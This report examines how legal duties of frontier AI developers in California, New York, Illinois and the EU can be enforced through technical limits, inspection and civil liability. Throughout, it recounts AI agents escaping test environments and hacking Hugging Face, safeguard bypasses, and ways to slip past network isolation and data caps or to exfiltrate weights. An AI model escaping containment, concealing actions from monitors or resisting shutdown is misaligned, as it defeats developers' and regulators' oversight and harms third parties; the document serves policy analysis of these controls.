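# Enforcing the duties of frontier AI developers with technical limits, official inspection and civil liability

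## What frontier developers owe and three ways to enforce it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place safety duties on these companies. A government can enforce such duties with technical limits that stop a breach as it happens, inspections by officials or auditors to find breaches, or civil liability, which lets injured people sue for damages afterwards.

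A model of this kind consists largely of an enormous set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers set the weights by repeatedly running text and other data through the model, comparing its output with a target, and adjusting the weights slightly. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computers can run the model. An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one.

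The running example will be the duty to keep an AI agent under test from reaching computers outside the test environment. Developers test hacking skill, for instance, by giving an agent a practice network to break into, and an agent that succeeds may also be able to escape the test environment. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that have become documented concerns.

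A network block enforces the duty by dropping every message the test machine sends outside. If the block has no gap, the agent can't connect, whatever commands it issues. An inspector would examine how engineers had configured the block, who could switch it off, and whether the logs show outbound traffic. A lawsuit starts only after an agent has got out and damaged someone's computer. The owner sues, and a court orders the developer to pay if the owner proves the case.

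### The duties and their dates

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a legislation archive, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training that modify the model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to reach that figure. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

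New York and Illinois copied both numbers. According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models are above the threshold today, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The firm interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

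The central duty in all three states is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. The statutes define that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

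SB 53 lists ten subjects for the framework to cover. They include the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The company chooses the content, so a developer that sets a lax threshold, publishes it and keeps to it has a good case that it has complied. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has slightly tighter wording. It requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's text says "approaches".

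Reporting duties apply alongside the framework. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, giving the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

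The states differ most on how fast a developer must report a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe one has, so a company cannot delay the deadline by investigating slowly. Illinois also sets 72 hours from reasonable belief. Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require notice within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. In New York that notice is in addition to the 72-hour report, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains.

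The protection of weights gets little attention in the state laws, where it is one of the ten framework subjects. The developer describes its practices for securing *unreleased* weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but none of the three states sets a security standard that those practices must meet.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it: two days for a serious disruption of critical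 infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
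| Published framework | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | Not in the Act itself |
| Incident report | 15 days, since 1 January 2026 | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Without undue delay, since 2 August 2025 |
| Notice of imminent danger | 24 hours, since 1 January 2026 | 24 hours, from 1 January 2027 | 24 hours, from 1 January 2027 | No separate deadline |
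| Protection of weights | Through the framework | Through the framework | Through the framework, from 2028 | Direct duty, since 2 August 2025 |

As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws in operation. The EU duties also apply, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. New York's law takes effect within weeks. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers must register by 1 January.

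Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from then on no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. But the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays two duties, the framework and an annual independent audit, until 2028, and a National Law Review summary of the signed Act gives the same dates. Transparency reports due in 2027 must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires a framework from any company large enough to be covered.

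Congress could still displace the state laws, though it had not done so by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the main federal attempts to override state AI rules so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the same areas that SB 53 and the laws modeled on it cover. One of the bill's two sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

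### Four kinds of duty

A court or an official can check some of these duties without visiting the developer but can hardly check others at all, so it helps to sort them by what the developer has to do.

A duty to disclose requires a developer to produce a document or make a statement. Most of the state laws consist of such duties: the published framework, the transparency report, the incident report, the quarterly summary, and registration in New York and Illinois. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also belongs in this category.

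Procedural duties govern a company's internal conduct. Large developers must review their framework every year. In California and Illinois, they must also keep an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns, and from 2028 Illinois will require them to hire an auditor. The duty to comply with one's own framework is also mostly procedural, and it is the most flexible duty in these laws because the company writes the framework itself.

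A duty to maintain a technical capability is met only if the capability works. The EU's cybersecurity duty is the clearest example. The state laws impose such a duty only indirectly, by requiring a company to maintain any particular defence it has promised in its framework. Bills that would require a working shutdown mechanism would add another duty of this kind.

The remaining duty is to avoid certain outcomes, such as stolen weights, deaths or an agent getting outside the test environment. The state statutes impose almost no duties of this kind. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk at length but does not forbid a developer to cause a catastrophe. It penalises missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and departures from the company's own framework. The duty not to harm others comes from general tort law, which lets people recover compensation for wrongful injury. All three states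 leave that law in place, and each statute expressly adds its duties to those under other law.

The test-environment duty is a duty to avoid an outcome, and neither the state laws nor the EU Act states it explicitly. But a state could enforce it through the developer's own framework. If a developer has written in its framework that it runs dangerous tests on isolated machines, and an engineer leaves a connection open, the company has broken its own rules and the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

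Incident reporting is a weaker way to enforce these duties than it looks. If an agent left its test environment, broke into a company's server and did $2 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it under state law. The state definitions of a critical safety incident cover weight theft, weight tampering or loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The break-in doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. It would otherwise be reportable only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could contest each of these conditions. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious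 harm to property, so the break-in is more likely to count there.

### Observable and verifiable

Whether anyone can enforce a duty depends on who can see a breach and who can prove it. Suppose a restaurant breaks the rules by leaving a pot of soup standing warm all afternoon. The breach is observable, because the cook and the owner, the parties involved, can tell that it has happened. But a health inspector who arrives the next morning finds a clean pot and two people who deny everything. The breach is not verifiable, because nobody can prove it to a third party to the standard that party requires. If the rules also require the kitchen to keep a thermometer log, the inspector can read the log, and a missing page is itself a breach. Keeping the log is a proxy duty, which is a verifiable duty that stands in for what the inspector cares about but cannot prove.

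In test isolation, too, outsiders can verify some facts more easily than others. Engineers who watch a test may see an agent probing for a way out. An outsider can verify that a firewall rule existed on a given date, or that a log records a connection to a foreign address, if someone kept the log and nobody altered it. It is far harder to establish whether the model "used deceptive techniques", because that depends on how people interpret its behaviour, and the developer's own staff may disagree. Yet the reporting duty in the $2 million example depended on this fact.

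The state usually has to rely on a developer's own count of the operations used in a training run, even to decide whether the developer meets the threshold for coverage. California's legislators recognized this problem in SB 53, which instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

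### The instruments compared

The network block in the example is a hard limit, a technical restriction on a measurable quantity or action that holds regardless of what the model has learned to do. Developers also rely on learned safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, but these work only with some probability. The first row of the table does not cover learned safeguards.

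| Instrument | When it acts | Who sets it in motion | What it must observe | Error it tends to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | At the moment of the attempted breach | Whoever installs it; after that it runs automatically | A measurable quantity or action, such as the destination of a network message | Blocks harmless actions; misses any route its designers did not foresee |
| Inspection | On a schedule, or after a report or complaint | An official, or an auditor whom the law requires | Records, system settings, test results, staff testimony | Passes a company whose paperwork is in order; misses what nobody recorded |
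| Civil liability | After harm | The injured party | The harm, its cause and, under a negligence rule, a lack of reasonable care | Lets harm go unpaid when the victim cannot trace it or the developer cannot pay for it |

Fixing a hard limit that blocks too much can create a way for an agent to escape. If a test needs software from the internet, a total block stops the test as well as the escape, so engineers open an exception, which then becomes the most likely way out. Inspection depends on timing. A firewall that was in order on the day of the visit may have had a hole in it the week before, and an inspector could learn that only from a log. But unlike a plaintiff, an inspector can find an open connection before any agent has used it.

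Civil liability requires the least advance knowledge of the three, because the court starts from the damage and nobody has to foresee the route the agent took. Under negligence, the plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but the developer holds the relevant evidence, including the firewall settings and logs. Under strict liability, the plaintiff must show only that the developer's agent caused the harm. In both cases, someone has to sue. The owner of a server that an agent has entered may see an intrusion from a rented machine, clean up and never learn that it came from an AI developer's test.

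## Limits built into hardware, software and access

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people as law does. Law threatens a penalty after the act, whereas code can make the act impossible. A driver in a hurry may risk a speeding fine, but if a device cuts the engine's fuel at 100 km/h, the driver cannot go faster and the police do not have to prove an offence. Lessig also warned that whoever writes the code makes a rule, often without the debate and the right of appeal that come with a statute.

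Only hard limits, such as the network block, work like the fuel cut-off. An attacker can get past a learned safeguard, such as a trained refusal or a classifier (a second model that screens requests), by trying repeatedly. If a classifier catches 99.9 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

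Real attempts to bypass safeguards are not independent, which often makes matters worse, because a trick that works once tends to work again. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model by June 2026, and the model then identified security holes in software and showed how to exploit them.

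A hard limit can also fail, because the software that enforces it may have bugs and a capable agent can look for them. But these bugs are ordinary engineering faults rather than faults in the model's training, and people know how to inspect for them and repair them.

### Where a chip is and what it runs

The chip is the deepest level at which a limit can be built in. A location check requires a secret key that the manufacturer has built into the chip. A server at a known address, say in Singapore, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.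 A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip cannot seem nearer than it is unless someone has extracted its key.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, runs a tool of this general kind called Fleet Intelligence. It estimates a chip's position from network delay and from telemetry, the operating data a machine sends back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Customers install the software, and Nvidia at first let most of them decline it. On 1 December 2026, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reported that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department can audit where the chips are. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that fail to comply, as TechRadar's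 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes.

A chip that turns up in the wrong country keeps running. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia's August 2025 statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". For now, the location check can only detect a misplaced chip, and enforcement depends on Nvidia or the Commerce Department acting on the reading.

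The Chip Security Act would require checks on advanced chips exported from the United States. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave companies six months to add location verification and required exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

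The committee's text is looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition under which a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, takes this to mean that the Commerce Department could choose audits and omit location signals. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

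The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has done so every year for half a century.

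Even a perfect location check would not reveal that a customer in China was using a chip lawfully located in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department has tried to address this with a rule in force since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters in China, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Chips do not identify the customer, so data centres have to do so and keep records, which officials have to check.

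Chips can also sign a report of what they are running, a process called attestation. When the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the chip signs the fingerprint. Changing one character of the software changes the fingerprint, so an outsider with a list of approved fingerprints can tell whether the machine started with approved software. Nvidia has offered attestation on its data-centre chips since the H100 generation.

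A developer can use attestation to enforce a hard limit by encrypting the weights and releasing the decryption key only to a chip whose report matches. A thief who copies the encrypted file then cannot run it elsewhere. The manufacturer vouches for the chip, and the developer decides which software may have the key. Although the fingerprint identifies the model, it does not show how the model will behave, which nobody can yet specify or prove in advance.

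These chip controls bear only indirectly on the duties of frontier developers, because the Chip Security Act would bind the companies that export chips, not OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, the same technology could address a weakness in the state laws, which rely on a developer's own count of the operations in a training run. A chip that signed a running total would give officials an independent figure, which none of the three states requires.

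### Closing and narrowing the network

Network isolation is one layer up, and the developer controls all of it. The firewall blocks any message leaving the test machine unless its destination is on an approved list. Listing approved destinations is much safer than listing forbidden ones, because nobody can name every address that an agent should not reach. Anyone who can edit the list can change what the agent can reach, and the people who can edit it are usually the developer's own engineers.

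An AI agent restricted to approved network destinations can still reach the internet through one of them. If a test machine may fetch software from an internal server that has its own internet connection, an agent that takes over the server can send messages from there. Looking up a website's address also sends a small message, and an attacker can hide data in a long series of lookups. Anadolu Agency reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

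Caps on outbound data help enforce the duty to protect model weights. A network device counts the bytes leaving the machines that store the weights and closes the connection when the total reaches the daily limit. Someone has to approve any increase in the limit, and a careful company would require two people to do so.

Suppose a model's weights fill 1 terabyte, roughly 500 billion numbers at 2 bytes each, and outgoing data is capped at 1 gigabyte a day. A thief who used the whole allowance every day would need 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to copy the weights out. By then the model would probably be out of date.

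The figure assumes that the thief needs every byte and has only this one channel. It also assumes that the counter catches all the traffic and that nobody raises the cap. Small changes make a large difference:

| What changes | Days to take the weights |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| The thief rounds each number from 16 bits to 4, losing some quality | 250 |
| Ten machines hold copies, each with its own daily allowance | 100 |
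| Both | 25 |

An employee who walks out with a copy on a hard drive needs an afternoon.

The cap also has to allow the model to answer customers. A chatbot that answers 10 million requests a day with 2,000 bytes each sends out 20 gigabytes of text, twenty times the cap in the example. Engineers would therefore have to send customers' answers over a separate link with its own limits, and monitor that link for stolen data hidden in ordinary-looking text. A cap on weights also does not stop a competitor from collecting a model's answers and training another model on them.

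Still, even 25 days is useful if someone monitors how much data is sent over the link. If the link uses its full allowance every night, they should investigate long before the transfer is complete.

### Slowing a model or shutting it down

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off one customer or all of them by cancelling the account keys sent with their requests. It can also assign the model fewer chips, so that it answers fewer requests per second, or shut it down by ending the programs that run it. These measures don't affect copies on other people's computers, whether the developer published the weights or someone stole them.

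Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want the law to require this ability. They introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told the press that no current law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. Developers surely have some kind of off switch, but without a legal duty, no official has a reason to check that it works.

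The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would cover an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. That is narrower than the state laws, whose $500 million threshold applies to a company's total revenue. On a literal reading, a model released in March would not be covered until the following January at the earliest, because it earned nothing the year before. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, could fix this when it writes the detailed definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and update every year.

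A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The agency would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version, but it would not have to adopt them. If it didn't, a company could comply while having few options between normal operation and a full shutdown.

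The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would count:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
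- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the developer or operator loses control, for instance because the system pursues a goal nobody intended, changes its own safety restrictions, or gains access to its own weights without permission.

The damage thresholds are far below those in the state laws, and loss of control requires no damage. Officials can count deaths and check whether a shutdown command failed, but proving that a system concealed an intention is harder because they would have to agree on what the intention was.

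The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws. This is a serious gap in a law about runaway agents, because if an agent escapes from a hacking test and breaks into another company's server, the developer can say that the incident began inside a structured test. An official might answer that the test ended when the agent left it, and the bill does not settle the question. The developer has a further defence if it has never offered the model to customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises both problems in discussing the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill.

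Any order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and telemetry, warn users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Homeland Security must then check the confirmation by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. This verification requirement matters more than the switch, because a company could cut off the public while still running the model for its own staff, and outsiders could not tell from the website.

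The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Fines reach $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general requirements and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, less than either maximum. But a company that earns more than $20 million a day ($7.3 billion a year) from a model might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to switch the model off, at least until the Attorney General obtained a court order, which the bill also allows.

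The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors must introduce it again. Lieu will then be better placed to push it, since he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. According to Anews, Paul argued that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need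 a kill switch in a program that analyses prescriptions. He offered a study committee instead, which Kennedy refused. The bill can still pass, but it must now go through the ordinary Senate process and faces the same deadline in January.

Paul's objection is somewhat persuasive against a bill covering "advanced" AI in general, but much less so against the Kill Switch Act, because few prescription programs require $100 million of computing and earn $500 million a year.

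Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let officials intervene earlier. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development of AI when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could use that power before any incident, even on a model still in testing, but they would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and the developer could dispute that prediction.

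### What can go wrong with a switch

Hard limits fail mostly through bad configuration. For example, an engineer opens the firewall for an afternoon and forgets to close it, or a new data centre comes online without the outbound cap. Shutdown switches are especially prone to this because companies hope never to use them, and an untested switch may not work. The obvious remedy is a drill in which the company stops a live model and times the shutdown. The Kill Switch Act does not expressly require drills, and it mandates inspection only after an emergency order.

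Nvidia argues that a remote switch in a chip would give hackers a way into the hardware, Export Compliance Daily reports. This is a good argument against a secret switch in every exported chip, but it is weaker against a shutdown tool on the developer's own servers, where administrators can already stop programs.

Hard limits also make no allowance for justified exceptions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after learning how Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards. Anthropic, quoted in Roll Call, said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not bar. The department lifted the restriction later that month.

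Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies depend on could cause the same kind of harm on a larger scale. The Kill Switch Act directs the agency to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. This is sensible, but a backup helps only if the customer has set one up beforehand.

Another concern is who would control a kill switch and how they might use it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that current proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who can activate the switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries about free speech. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandatory switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". A 2010 proposal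 in Congress for emergency powers over the internet failed partly because of such fears.

Defenders of the Act can point out that the government could not operate the controls itself. Homeland Security would have to order the company to act, report the order to Congress and defend it in court if the company sued. These checks are real but slow, since an order stays in force during the appeal. The Act also requires companies to be able to suspend a single account that the *Secretary* identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. An order to do so can come only after a covered incident, but a government that wanted to silence a particular user would then have the means to do it.

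Kennedy's bill avoids that risk by leaving the switch with the company, which loses revenue for every hour its model is off. It may therefore wait too long. I̶n̶ ̶p̶r̶a̶c̶t̶i̶c̶e̶,̶ 

the choice between the two bills depends on whether one fears a hasty official more than a reluctant company.

Thierer also objects that a legal minimum becomes the standard "that everyone just tries to meet", so companies stop competing on safety. This can happen, but the objection assumes that companies now compete on the quality of their off switches. Customers cannot see those switches and have little reason to pay for better ones. A minimum would therefore do more good here than in a market where buyers can compare products, if someone tests whether companies meet it. Thierer is more convincing when he says that American law does not govern Chinese systems, since a US shutdown order would have no effect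 on a foreign model on foreign servers.

Limits become outdated as technology changes. If computing prices halve, a developer can build an equally dangerous system for half the money and may fall below the $100 million threshold. Annual updates to the definitions are the right remedy, if the agency keeps to them. The committee text of the Chip Security Act is worse, since it calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Read strictly, that would tie a requirement that starts up to a year later to the technology available on that date.

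### Duties that a hard limit can express

A hard limit can express a duty if the duty can be restated as a number or a list of permitted actions, applied at a point that engineers control. "Keep the weights secure" is too vague for a machine to enforce, but a machine can enforce a limit of 1 gigabyte a day on data sent from the machines that store the weights. A legislature could likewise require that a test machine connect only to listed addresses, or that a model stop answering within ten minutes of an order. The Kill Switch Act comes close to this last rule, but its phrase "as soon as practicable" doesn't give engineers or inspectors a specific time limit to build to or test against.

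Software can also enforce some procedural duties well. It can keep a firewall closed until two named people have approved opening it, and it can record who they were. It can block a model's release until someone uploads a transparency report, but it cannot check whether the report is true. A machine also cannot enforce a duty to take reasonable care, because what is reasonable depends on the circumstances and people have to judge it afterwards.

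A duty to avoid an outcome can be only partly translated into technical limits. The duty to keep a test agent off other people's computers covers every route the agent might take, including routes nobody has thought of, but a network block covers only the routes that pass through it. If the law required only the block, a developer could comply fully even if its agent got out another way.

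## Inspection by public authorities and accredited auditors

A network block works only while engineers leave it switched on, and an inspector can check whether they have done so. The European Union has the most complete procedure for such inspections. The European Commission first used it in August 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers.

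### An EU inspection from trigger to appeal

The Commission's talks with OpenAI and Anthropic began with the companies' own reports. On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, officials said that both companies had briefed them before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission can also act on an alert from the panel of independent scientists that advises it, or on a complaint from a business that builds products on the model.

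Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents because it applies only to models already on the market, not to models under test. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A court may not accept this, since an escape is not a sale. Even if it does, the Commission could investigate an unreleased model's escape but could not check the firewall beforehand, and checking beforehand is the main advantage of inspection over a lawsuit.

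The next step is a request for documents. The Commission sent its first requests in late August, in two sets, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

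Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If an agent escaped, the Commission would want the firewall's settings and logs, with the date of every change.

The Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the Act if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may then appoint outside experts and require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for this purpose, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

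The AI Act does not let officials arrive unannounced at the developer of a general-purpose model, seal rooms and copy files, as they can when investigating a price-fixing cartel. They can test whether a model is able to break out of a sealed environment, though a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. They depend on what OpenAI sends them to learn how it had configured its own environment in July.

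If the Commission finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let the company reply before imposing a fine. It can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a dialogue with the company and make binding any commitments the company offers.

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover. The same maximum applies to refusing access to a model or answering a request misleadingly.

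The company can appeal to the EU's General Court and then, on points of law, to the Court of Justice. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An order normally stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

As far as the Commission has said publicly, its safety inquiry has reached the request for documents and gone no further.

### What state officials may read, test or enter

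California's SB 53 has no comparable procedure. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. To investigate, he has to use powers he already held under other laws.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 and soon afterwards served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). If a company answers a subpoena poorly, the state has to ask a judge to compel a better answer.

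California Attorney General Bonta went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found.

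The lawsuit rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000.

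The state's other demands matter more, because an injunction could change how OpenAI runs its tests, and a lawsuit lets the state's lawyers demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, are also seeking information from OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, according to Singh in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

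New York's RAISE Act gives supervision of large AI developers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office registers these developers, can write rules and must report every year. A developer that breaks the law once faces a penalty of at most $1 million, which the Attorney General has to seek, and the maximum rises to $3 million for any further violation. The department's examiners routinely inspect banks on site, but the Act does not expressly let the new office inspect AI companies that way.

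Illinois relies on private auditors. From 2028, each large developer must hire one every year, and the auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. According to National Law Review, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report, and must send these same documents, rather than the full report, to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. A company that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties as in New York.

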